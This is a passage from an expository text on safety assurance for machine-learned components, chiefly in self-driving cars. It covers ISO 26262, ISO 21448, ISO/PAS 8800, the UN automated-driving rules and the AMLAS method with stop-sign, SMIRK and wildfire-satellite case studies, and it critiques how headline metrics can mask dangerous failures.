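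The safety-relevant part of a specification is easier to write when engineers can describe the danger in measurable terms, such as blood pressure and dose, or a robot's speed and force. For a pedestrian detector, the dangerous error is failing to detect a pedestrian, so this part of the specification must include a concept that nobody can define. Partial descriptions help a little. Salay and Czarnecki suggest using features that pedestrians usually have, such as a head, limbs and a characteristic way of moving, but a detector that relied on these might miss someone under a large umbrella.

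Another reply is that if data serves as the specification, engineers should write requirements for the data. Paterson and colleagues ask for data that is relevant to the operating environment, accurately labelled, balanced between cases, and complete. Adelard has a similar list and adds that the data must cover accidents and sensor failures. These demands can conflict. A leak detector may need more examples of leaks than normal operation produces, but adding them means the dataset no longer matches normal operation. Checking completeness also requires something to compare the data with. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found only one framework that addressed this, by Barzamini and Rahimi. It collects the concepts in a field from other sources and checks which of them the dataset lacks. It can reveal that a road dataset contains no wheelchairs, but only if wheelchairs appear in those sources.

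Engineers can also describe the environment and look for what causes the component to fail in it. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* recommends standard vocabularies for the input space, together with causal safety analysis, which looks for the root causes of poor performance. For example, low sun on a wet road produces glare, which reduces the contrast between a pedestrian's dark coat and the background, so the component misses the pedestrian. An engineer can use this chain to decide what to photograph, what to test and when the car should slow down, which would not be possible from an overall failure rate alone. Like a fault tree, however, this analysis includes only the causes that somebody has thought of.

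*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) observes that safety requirements are scattered across regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and people's unstated expectations. It proposes using large AI models to draft candidate requirements from this material. People and formal consistency checks would then filter the candidates. This could reduce the number of requirements that engineers overlook, but it would help less with expectations that nobody has written down. The paper also does not settle how to resolve requirements that contradict each other.

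### Conventional methods that still work

Much of conventional safety engineering happens before anyone decides how to build a component, and that part still applies when behaviour is learned from data. A team can study the hazards of a car or a drug pump, and decide how often it may miss a stop sign or give an overdose, without knowing whether the component will contain a neural network. For this reason, Paterson and colleagues write the component's first safety requirements without referring to machine learning. In Adelard's view, established guidance on deciding whether a risk is acceptable also still applies.

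Adelard expects developers of AI components to follow a clearly defined lifecycle, like any other developers. The method of configuration control, which means recording the version of everything that went into a product, changes little, but the record must now include the training data, the training process and the trained model. Hardware still fails at random and programmers still make ordinary mistakes in the code around a model, so engineers need the usual methods for both.

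Static analysis, in which a tool examines code without running it, also works on the software that executes the model, and can prove that certain kinds of run-time error will never crash it. The network can still fail to recognise a person in front of the car, because the error lies in its parameters, which the code has processed correctly. Adelard sees few options besides outside testing of the model for behaviour that comes from the parameters. It expects the justification to depend mainly on whether the wider system can tolerate the model's failures, or detect them and recover.

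## Extending established safety standards to cover AI

Much of conventional engineering still applies to systems with a learned component, so many safety engineers would rather extend the existing standards than replace them. A carmaker that already follows a standard has trained its staff in it, its suppliers deliver the documents it requires, and outside assessors know what to look for in them. The standards also contain lessons from past accidents, which could easily be left out of new rules written by people who know AI better than conventional engineering.

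Common standards also make companies comparable. The UK Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles, argues that international rules give everyone the same safety baseline and assessment methods. This lowers the cost of entering a market and helps safety technology spread. Without such rules, manufacturers have feared that other countries would block a vehicle developed for one market, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

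Some evidence suggests that extending established standards is practical. When a United Nations forum adopted global rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026, it also amended about 90 older vehicle regulations (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The older regulations still apply, even to vehicles without driver controls.

### One missed pedestrian under three road-vehicle standards

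The car industry has extended its standards further than most industries have. ISO 26262 deals with faults, ISO 21448 with functional insufficiencies, and ISO/PAS 8800 with AI. Suppose a self-driving car in a town fails to brake for someone crossing the road. Each standard addresses a different cause of this hazard. The numbers in the example are invented, except for the hardware target.

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. The development team rates each hazardous event by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation occurs and whether anyone could still prevent the harm. If a driverless car fails to brake for a pedestrian, the pedestrian could die. Cars meet pedestrians constantly, and this car has no driver to press the brake, so the braking function gets the highest of the standard's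 four integrity levels. The team then looks for malfunctions that could stop the car from braking. For example, a memory fault could freeze the camera image, so that the detector keeps processing an old picture of an empty road. To catch this fault, the team adds a counter that changes with every frame. If the counter stops for a tenth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 1.4 metres, the car slows down using its radar. At this integrity level, the standard's usual target for random hardware failures that defeat the braking function is fewer than one in 100 million hours.

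The frame counter does not help when the camera works correctly but glare from low sun on a wet road hides a person in a dark coat. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". In its terms, the detector's weakness at low contrast is a functional insufficiency, and the glare that turns this weakness into dangerous behaviour is a triggering condition. Engineers classify scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce the known hazardous scenarios by improving the detector or restricting its use, for instance by making the car drive slowly in glare. They look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving, until they can argue that few enough remain.

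To decide what is few enough, the team sets an acceptance criterion, which can be a number. An annex to the standard shows how to work back from an acceptable rate of harm, A, to an acceptable rate of the hazardous behaviour, R:

A = R × P(exposure) × P(no one avoids the collision) × P(severe injury).

Suppose the team accepts one severe injury from this hazard in 100 million hours, so that A is 10⁻⁸ per hour. The hazardous behaviour is that the detector stops detecting a person for more than half a second. Suppose also that the person is in the car's path in one of every 100 such cases, that nobody avoids the collision in one of every 10 of those, and that one collision in 10 causes severe injury. These probabilities multiply to 10⁻⁴, so R is 10⁻⁸ divided by 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁴ per hour. The detector may therefore fail in this way at most once in 10,000 hours, a rate that is far easier to measure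 than one injury in 100 million hours.

This calculation can go wrong in the same way as the fault tree for the syringe pump. Each probability has to be correct for the situations where the detector fails. If glare is worst when children are walking home from school, a person will be in the car's path more than once in 100 times, and the permitted failure rate will be too high.

ISO 21448 covers machine learning only briefly, so it gives the team little guidance on what to change in the detector. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds that guidance. The team uses it to turn the requirements from the other two standards into requirements for the AI element, here the pedestrian-detection network. The team then examines the network's training for causes of the weakness and might find, for example, that the dataset contains very few images of people against low sun.

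The standard defines a lifecycle for datasets, similar to the one engineers already use for software. The team first writes requirements for the data, such as 5,000 images of people against low sun on wet roads, including children and wheelchair users, with no street appearing in both the training set and the test set. The team then designs the dataset, collects and labels the images, verifies that they meet the requirements, and validates that a dataset meeting those requirements is suitable for its purpose. It also carries out a safety analysis to find errors that the data could introduce, and maintains the dataset as roads and clothing change. Finally, it writes an assurance argument that the remaining errors of the AI element are acceptable.

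The rule about streets would catch a detector that had learned to recognise particular street corners, as the X-ray algorithm might learn a hospital's name. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a written list that an assessor can read and criticise, which a folder of images does not provide. But it does not solve the specification problem, because somebody must still decide which kinds of people and light to list.

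Other standards cover the whole vehicle. BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025) is the British edition of ISO/TS 5083, which gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating the safety of systems at automation levels 3 and 4. Level 3 systems need a person to take over when prompted, while level 4 systems do not. According to BSI, the document exempts systems already in operation or under development when it was published.

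UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product. It lists many hazards and common mistakes that the safety case must consider and requires an independent assessment, but it does not set a minimum level of driving performance. A young company can therefore learn from others' mistakes, as it would from an older standard, and still choose its own sensors and algorithms.

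### Three uses of AI in functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system, such as an automatic brake, working correctly. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, applies to functional safety in any industry and separates three uses of AI:

- **AI carries out the safety function.** A network detects the pedestrian and triggers the emergency brake.
- **A conventional safety function protects people from equipment that AI controls.** A network steers a factory robot, and a light curtain cuts the power when somebody comes too close.
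- **AI helps to develop a safety function.** A language model writes code for a syringe pump's cut-off, but the finished pump contains no AI.

The first use is the hardest to justify, since the network's errors directly weaken the protection. In the second, most of the safety argument can concern the light curtain, which engineers can assess with existing standards. The third may enter a product without its buyer knowing. Adelard expects commercial off-the-shelf products to contain more and more code written by language models, so a nuclear operator that has decided against AI may still depend on AI-written code.

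The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough for Class I, which could include a small model that engineers can fully inspect. Class II also requires other methods, but engineers can identify a sufficient set. Nobody yet knows a sufficient set for Class III. With these classes, standards writers can extend their work to some kinds of AI without claiming to cover all of them. Given its doubts about specification and testing, Adelard would presumably put many neural networks in Class III.

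TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements for a company to comply with. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to provide requirements in one part, guidance in a second and examples in a third. In April 2026 the third part was still a committee draft, so national standards bodies could ask for substantial changes.

### How aviation differs

Aviation regulators are also extending their existing rules to AI, but more cautiously. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI into systems that assist a person (level 1), work in a team with a person (level 2), or act with much more independence (level 3). In November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI, which cover levels 1 and 2. EASA planned a second proposal to apply these rules to particular areas of aviation.

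The technical standard that would support such rules has two names, SAE ARP6983 and EUROCAE ED-324, because an American and a European standards body are writing it together. Work began in 2019, and the document was still a draft at the end of 2025. The first version is limited to models that finish learning before they go into service. Under the draft, one group of engineers trains the model and describes it exactly, and another group turns that description into software under DO-178C, the existing guideline. Conventional methods can then show that the software on the aircraft reproduces the trained model. The new standard has to address how to show that the trained model does what the aircraft needs.

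Automotive and aviation engineers both start from hazards, write requirements for data and use older standards for ordinary hardware and software. The two industries differ in how they treat remaining errors. Under the road standards, a team may argue that a known error rate is acceptable, even in a car with no driver. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures leaves almost no room for a network that sometimes makes mistakes. EASA therefore said in a 2024 concept paper that it expected to limit applications in which AI would need software level A or B, the two most demanding levels.

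For now, aviation can avoid the hardest cases by keeping a pilot and a conventional system in charge. A company that wants to sell driverless taxis cannot do this, which helps explain why the road standards went further sooner, but their methods may still not be good enough.

### The UN rules for automated driving

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules that countries can enforce for fully automated driving systems. The forum belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but the United States, China and Japan also take part.

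GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page from a service that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises the UNECE text. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, and UN News adds that audits must cover this system throughout the life of the driving system. The manufacturer must also test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The test environments, including the simulators, must meet credibility criteria, since a simulator that renders glare badly would provide little evidence of how the vehicle performs in low sun.

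The manufacturer must also submit a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk. After the vehicle goes on sale, the manufacturer must monitor and report on its performance, and the vehicle must store safety-relevant data. The American law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), notes that the rules emphasise the safety case rather than a single performance figure.

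The benchmark for the safety case is a "competent and careful human driver". The Department for Transport considers this a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Members of the public at its workshops moderately supported the benchmark but often found it ambiguous. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposal for the official guidance that would let a manufacturer compare its system with a model of a driver, check it against a set of good driving behaviours, or combine the two. No approach would count as better than another, but the manufacturer would have to explain its choice.

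Countries belong to two different vehicle treaties, so the forum adopted the same rules in two forms:

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 agreement, 62 parties | 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China |
| Vote on 24 June 2026 | Unanimous, with more than half of the parties taking part | 13 countries in favour |
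| Who reviews the safety case | A government type-approval authority | An assessor that the country designates |
| Recognition of approvals abroad | Yes | No |
| Start | Around 30 January 2027, unless too many parties object | When each country puts it into national law |

The rows on votes and recognition follow CTV News. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes who reviews the safety case under the draft. According to a United Nations treaty notice (2026) dated 30 July, the parties to the 1958 agreement have six months to object to Regulation No. 185. It takes effect at the end of that period unless more than one-fifth of them (at least 13 of the 62) object. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. Under the 1998 agreement, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains,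 each country begins its own process to adopt all or part of the text. A country that decides it cannot do so must give its reasons in writing.

François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party that prepared the rules, argues in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) that their greatest value is replacing fragmented national approaches with a common framework. Early signs suggest that national differences will shrink but not disappear. China has based a mandatory standard on the UN draft but added more detailed provisions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, is collecting comments until July 2027 on an update to its voluntary guidance. In Great Britain, a vehicle with type approval will still need a separate authorisation that it can drive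 safely and legally without a driver. Even so, a manufacturer should be able to reuse much of one good safety case in all three countries.

### Whether following a standard is enough

Adelard raises a serious objection to relying on standards. British nuclear regulation requires two kinds of support for a computer-based system. One is production excellence, which usually means showing that developers followed accepted standards or good practice. Adelard finds it hard to identify good practice for AI, because development is often experimental and varies with the algorithm, the data and the resources available. A written standard could therefore soon be out of date. Adelard also doubts that following any standard would keep errors out of a trained model.

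The second kind of support is an independent assessment of the finished system, which could in principle compensate for weak standards. But the assessors, like the developers, can do little more than test a trained model from the outside, so Adelard's objection applies to both kinds.

Recent work at the UN supports the claim that good practice is unsettled. In autumn 2026 the forum's working group on AI was still collecting literature and agreeing on terms and definitions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October, less than four months after the vote on the driving rules, Japan proposed a review of how they apply to end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's concerns include limited insight into the model's decisions and difficulty finding the causes of accidents. A car with such a system may have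 no separate pedestrian detector, so an engineer using ISO/PAS 8800 would have to find something else to apply the requirement about people in low sun to.

Standards writers have tried to keep their standards from going out of date by regulating the organisation and the safety argument instead of the algorithm. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy, praises the UN rules for being technology-neutral. The Netherlands has proposed going further by having carmakers run an AI management system, in line with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, that controls data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. Regulators would then not need a special test procedure for each AI product.

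This probably makes the rules last longer, but it also makes companies harder to compare. Two assessors reading different safety cases, each with its own version of a careful driver, may apply quite different standards. The UK has already pointed out that Regulation No. 185 lacks provisions for assessing some of its requirements. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the forum received a long guidance document in November 2026, meant to harmonise how authorities and manufacturers apply the rules. How comparable the safety cases are will depend heavily on that guidance.

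The newer standards, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, allow for errors that remain despite a careful process. A developer has to estimate what remains and argue that it is acceptable. This is a different reply to Adelard's objection that good practice may not prevent faults, and a fair one, but it means that a certificate of compliance provides less assurance than it did for conventional software. More of the confidence has to come from test results and experience on the road.

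Aviation also relied on experience, which Rushby links to the slow introduction of new aircraft types. The UN rules require monitoring and reporting, which should provide similar information, but driverless cars may spread much faster than airliners did. The International Energy Agency, cited by CTV News, counted about 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025 and forecasts between 700,000 and three million worldwide by 2035. Even the lower forecast is almost ninety times the 2025 count, so a flaw that the standards missed could reach many cars before anyone recognised it.

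## Arguing safety through each stage of machine learning

Carmakers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 have to argue that a trained network's remaining errors are acceptable. The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) gives teams new to such arguments detailed guidance on what to include. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) set out the first version, and Paterson and colleagues revised it for a journal in 2025. The method has supported guidance for defence, healthcare and cars, including the work on ISO/PAS 8800.

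AMLAS divides safety assurance into six stages that run alongside development. At each stage, the engineers produce records, called artefacts, and use them to complete an argument pattern. A pattern is a safety argument in GSN with blanks to fill in. The top goal of the first pattern is that an unnamed component "satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". The engineers fill in the component's name and attach the documents that describe the system and the environment. Together, the six completed patterns form a safety case for the component.

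| Stage | Main artefacts | Claim they support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component; descriptions of the system and its environment | The component meets the safety requirements that the system places on it |
| 2. Requirements | The same requirements in machine learning terms; results of validating them | The translation keeps the intent of the originals |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification; three datasets | The data is good enough to develop and verify the model |
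| 4. Learning | The model; a development log; internal test results | The developers built the model in a suitable way, and it passes their own tests |
| 5. Verification | Independent test results, with mathematical proofs where possible | The model meets its requirements on inputs that played no part in development |
| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions; integration test results | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the real system |

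A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. Patterns save effort and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous. A completed pattern also proves little by itself, because engineers can fill every blank with weak evidence. The method therefore requires a written justification at many points, and assessors learn most from these justifications.

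### Scoping the stop-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a network that finds stop signs in a self-driving car's camera images. The car may enter a junction at speed if it misses a sign, or be hit from behind if it stops for a sign that isn't there. The sign's position matters too, because a sign on a motorway exit does not apply to cars that stay on the motorway.

The engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles they can accept, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Together with the number of signs the car will meet, this gives an acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The frame rate and the car's decision software determine how many frames must show the sign before the car reacts, and the car's top speed and worst-case braking determine the distance. The authors do not print the arithmetic, but they arrive at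 three requirements:

- **Detection:** the component detects any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames where a sign is within 80 metres.
- **False detection:** the probability of reporting a stop sign on the route where none exists is below 1% in each frame.
- **Location:** the component places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

In the 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues allow a conventional backup to reduce the burden on the network, as at Sizewell B. A human supervisor can do the same, provided the engineers consider how people come to over-trust automation.

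The pattern for this stage includes an explicit assumption that the wider safety process has identified the right requirements. Checking that assumption is outside the scope of AMLAS and is left to the safety case for the whole vehicle and to methods such as SACE, York's companion guidance. An overlooked hazard or an incomplete description of the roads would therefore undermine all six stages, however well the team carried them out.

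### What "95% of frames" allows

The strict-sounding detection requirement can be read in two very different ways. Suppose the camera supplies ten frames a second and the car approaches at 50 km/h. The car covers the last 80 metres in just under six seconds, so the network has about 58 frames in which to detect each sign.

A tester might pool the frames from all twenty signs, which gives 1,160 frames. A network that detects 19 of the signs in every frame and never detects the twentieth scores 1,102 out of 1,160, or 95%. The network passes the test even though the car drives through one junction in twenty without stopping.

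Suppose instead that the network has a 5% chance of missing each frame, independently of the others. The chance of missing the same sign ten times in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The pooled score is still 95%, but this car would practically never miss a sign altogether.

Real networks fall between these cases, often too close to the bad one, because a tree branch that hides a sign in one frame usually hides it in the next. Engineers can avoid the problem by applying the requirement to each sign separately, for instance by requiring a certain number of detections before the car comes within 40 metres of it. They already have the information they need, since their analysis began with the chance of missing a single sign.

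The limit on false detections has the same weakness. At ten frames a second, a rate of 1% produces about 360 false frames an hour. The car can ignore scattered false detections by waiting for several detections in a row before it brakes. But if most of them come from a few red advertising boards, they will occur in consecutive frames and the car will brake.

### Whether a score of 0.90 captures the requirements

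In the requirements stage, engineers turn these statements into requirements they can measure on a model. Under this method, they must set at least one requirement for performance and one for robustness. Hawkins and colleagues stress that some errors are more dangerous than others. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than reading it as 30.

For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision and require at least 0.90. An object detector gives each box that it draws a confidence score. Developers measure the box's overlap with the hand-drawn one as intersection over union, the area that both boxes share divided by the total area that they cover, and count the box as correct if this is high enough. Accepting boxes with lower confidence scores raises recall but usually lowers precision, which is the share of reported boxes that are correct. Average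 precision summarises this trade-off as the area under a curve:

AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr,

where p(r) is the precision at recall r. The "mean" is an average over types of object, so for stop signs alone it changes nothing.

The score depends on recall, precision and overlap, so Paterson and colleagues describe it as a weighted assessment of all three safety requirements. They add that engineers must show that the chosen threshold satisfies each requirement. A threshold of 0.90 doesn't guarantee this. For example, a detector might find the sign in 90% of frames, miss it in the rest, and make no false detections. Its precision would be 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and zero beyond that, so its average precision would be exactly 0.90. It would pass despite missing the sign in 10% of frames, twice what the detection requirement permits.

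High precision on a test set does not guarantee that most detections on the road will be correct, because precision depends on how common signs are. A detector might find 95% of signs and give a false report in 1% of the frames without one. If half the test frames contain a sign, its precision is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.01), or 99%. On a road where one frame in 1,000 contains a sign, the detector averages 0.95 correct detections and 9.99 false ones per 1,000 frames, so its precision is 0.95 / (0.95 + 9.99), or about 9%.

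For the location requirement, the paper requires engineers to show that an overlap too small for the metric would also violate the 1.2-metre limit. Safety requires the converse, that any sign placed more than 1.2 metres out also fails the metric. Suppose the car judges distance from a sign's apparent size. A box 5% too small in each direction still has an overlap of about 0.90, which most developers would call excellent, but it places a sign 80 metres away about four metres too far from the car.

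The score therefore does not capture what the vehicle needs, at least without further evidence. But the example is only an illustration, and Hawkins and colleagues warned in 2021 that systems built around a single measure may meet their acceptance criteria and still behave in unintended ways. AMLAS also has a validation step that could catch the problem, in which experts review the translated requirements or simulate a system that only just meets them. A simulated car with the 90% detector above would soon miss a sign. It would be safer to use average precision to guide development and to test the three original requirements directly.

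Another approach, which keeps the numbers tied to the hazard throughout, comes from Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They break a system safety target down into reliability requirements for its components, and argue that the learned component meets its share. Paterson and colleagues object that this work does not explain how to connect the safety case with model development activities. AMLAS and this approach could complement each other, since AMLAS is strong on those activities but vague about where its numbers come from.

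The robustness requirement says that the score of 0.90 must hold across a range of conditions:

| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0°, 30°, 60° |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage | None, minor, severe |

Domain experts choose these conditions. The list does not include snow, so a network could meet the requirement and still fail to recognise a snow-covered sign. Engineers also need to state whether 0.90 must hold for each combination or only on average, for the same reason they need to define "95% of frames".

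### Four properties of good data

Like ISO/PAS 8800, AMLAS has engineers write requirements for the data before they collect it. It groups these requirements under four properties.

**Relevance** is how well the data matches the place where the system will be used and the equipment it will use. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany and the car will drive in the UK, so the team must remove signs that British roads do not have. The images were also taken with a different camera from the car's, and the team argues that the two cameras have identical resolution and comparable performance.

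**Completeness** is how well the data covers the conditions in the robustness requirement. The team asks for samples of every viable combination of conditions. The table above has 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, some of which could not occur. The team finds too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. However, the example counts images for each condition separately, which can miss gaps, since a dataset may contain many images of fog and many of darkness but none of fog in the dark.

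**Accuracy** concerns measurement and labelling. Labellers must draw each box around the whole sign, including any part hidden by a branch. The team trains the labellers and checks a random sample of their work. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study by Krause and others in which three eye specialists labelled retinal images. When the specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of a majority vote, the same model made 30% fewer errors.

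**Balance** is the distribution of examples across classes and important features. The requirement here is an equal number of samples for every sign in the Highway Code. Signs warning about particular kinds of wildlife are too rare, so the team merges them into one class, and it discards some of the many speed-limit signs. Merging equalises the numbers partly by changing what counts as a class, so somebody should check that the car never needs to tell the merged signs apart. Balance between classes can also hide other imbalances. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure, whose training data was 93.6% male.

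The team then creates three datasets. Developers train and adjust the model on development data, compare candidate models on internal test data, and never see the verification data. The claim that the data is sufficient depends heavily on expert judgment, because the four properties describe the data, not the behaviour of a network trained on it. Synthetic rain, for instance, helps only if it affects the network the same way real rain does.

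### Training, verification and deployment

During model learning, the developers log each important decision and the reasons for it. For the stop signs they choose YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors. To save time, they start with a network from the vision system of a self-driving truck. They must explain in the log why this network is useful for a car, since the truck's camera may sit much higher. Training involves chance, so the developers produce many candidate models. They discard those that fail on the internal test data and choose, from the rest, the model with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. Choosing the best of many candidates on one dataset favours a model that did well by luck, so the internal results look better than they should.

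Verification guards against this if the verifiers work independently. Paterson and colleagues want the verifiers' data to be realistic but difficult, with more than the usual share of extreme conditions and of combinations that trouble human drivers, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. The data does not need to be balanced or complete. If the team cannot photograph a difficult scene, it alters existing images.

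Engineers can sometimes supplement tests with mathematical proof. The tool DeepCert represents fog as a change to the image with strength ε, and can prove that a network will classify an image correctly whenever ε is below a certain value. In an illustrative graph, the detector falls below 0.90 once ε exceeds 0.5. If the car will never encounter thicker fog than that, this supports the robustness claim. However, the proof covers only the images in the verification set, and it offers little assurance if the formula for fog does not resemble what a real camera records. Many networks used in industry are also still too large for such methods.

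In the last stage, engineers install the model in the car. The car's computer needs a lighter software library than the one the developers used, and this library stores the network's weights at lower numerical precision. Rounding millions of weights can change the outputs, so a model that scored 0.91 in the laboratory might score 0.89 in the car. The engineers therefore repeat the verification tests on the car's hardware to show that the three original safety requirements still hold.

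They also log every assumption about sensors, software and the kinds of input the model will receive, and specify monitors to detect when an assumption stops being true. The deployment claim fails if an assumption becomes false and nobody notices, or if use reveals a hazard nobody considered, as happened with an AMLAS-based system for diagnosing prostate cancer.

### SMIRK: emergency braking for pedestrians

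The stop-sign example doesn't use a trained network. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built one and published its complete safety case with the code and data. They worked in Sweden, independently of the York team. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. When its radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLO network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A runtime monitor, which the team calls a safety cage, then rejects the image if it differs too much from the training data. SMIRK brakes only if the network detects a pedestrian and the monitor accepts the image.

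The team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't one, which they call ghost braking. They judged that a driver could often compensate for a missed pedestrian by braking but could do almost nothing about ghost braking, so the safety cage guards against it.

The operational design domain was very small: a straight rural road in clear daylight, a car travelling at up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who had to be upright. Even so, the safety case needed 34 artefacts. The simulator generated 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures and 100 scenarios with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. The team divided the figures between the datasets, so the test figures (a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker) did not appear in the training data. Engineers from a different company tested the network on 208,884 images.

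| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of all images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m, as a share of all images | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

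The limit on five-frame sequences restricts misses that occur close together, which "95% of frames" alone does not. The requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences, but the published results apply a limit of 3%. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets every requirement, although with the safety cage on, it meets this one only at the 3% limit.

The detector would have passed easily without the monitor, which caused the additional misses. It raised the number of misses within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. In the breakdown by pedestrian type, 92% of the increase came from images of the construction worker, the only man in the verification data. His unfamiliar appearance had apparently caused the monitor to prevent braking. Misses of him rose from 54 to 2,600, or almost 4% of his images. All of the increase occurred within 50 metres of the car, yet the system remained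 well inside its 7% limit for that range. The team had added the monitor to control one hazard, but it made the other worse, and the overall thresholds were too loose to reveal this.

The team also ran the whole system through 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. It braked at the earliest possible moment in every one, including the four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. The component had met its requirement to identify the pedestrian and start braking. Whether a car should travel that fast when someone could appear 20 metres ahead has to be decided for the vehicle as a whole. In 13 further tests with simple shapes, SMIRK never braked.

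Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated scenes contain only what a programmer put there, so the network was exposed to very few of the things that could be mistaken for a person in real camera footage. They expect the requirements to carry over to a real car, but the data and deployment stages to change the most.

### The wildfire alert: real images and a failed land type

In *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) used real photographs in applying AMLAS to a planned group of eight small satellites that would look for fires over Oregon. A neural network on board each satellite would mark the burning area in each image, and the satellite would send a 5-kilobyte text alert instead of the 20-megabyte image. NASA's existing service, FIRMS, can take up to about 51 hours to report a fire after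 it becomes visible.

The hazards are a missed fire and a false alert that sends out firefighters. The team required the network to find 95% of fires, keep the marked area within six pixels (180 metres) of the real fire, and raise no more than 52 false alerts a month. They took these limits mostly from the performance of FIRMS. Translating between safety requirements and model requirements was easier than for stop signs because a pixel corresponds to a fixed distance on the ground.

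The developers trained the network on satellite images from 2018, mainly of South America. On 1,000 internal test images it missed eight fires and raised no false alerts. A team from another organisation then chose images from elsewhere, including farmland in North Dakota, forest in New Zealand and the urban area around Tokyo. None of the urban images met the requirements, because the network reported many fires that did not exist. The developers had noted earlier that intense urban heat might be mislabelled as fire in their training data, which could explain the failure. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the network is unsuitable for urban areas and that the safety case must state this limit. Only one other image failed, and they had not yet found out why.

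This is good evidence for independent verification, since the internal tests had revealed nothing wrong. It also shows the value of recording known flaws in the data, although the team might have avoided the problem if it had acted on the note about labels.

The final tests fed real images of Oregon to the network in a simulation that included the hardware. The team had to judge by eye which detections were correct, because FIRMS had observed the area at different times. They used three standards of judgment:

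| Standard | Missed fires | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

All three results satisfy the limit on missed fires, since the network made 921 detections in total. The critical result of 96 false alerts is almost twice the limit of 52, though Hawkins and colleagues say it "marginally missed" the limit. The limit is also loose, because it applies the FIRMS average for the whole United States, 52 false alerts a month among about 5,000 detections, to a single state. About 1% of FIRMS detections are wrong, compared with about 3% of the new network's by the moderate standard and nearly 10% by the critical one. Only the generous standard supports a claim that the network matches FIRMS on false alerts.

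### Conceded limits and the extension to reinforcement learning

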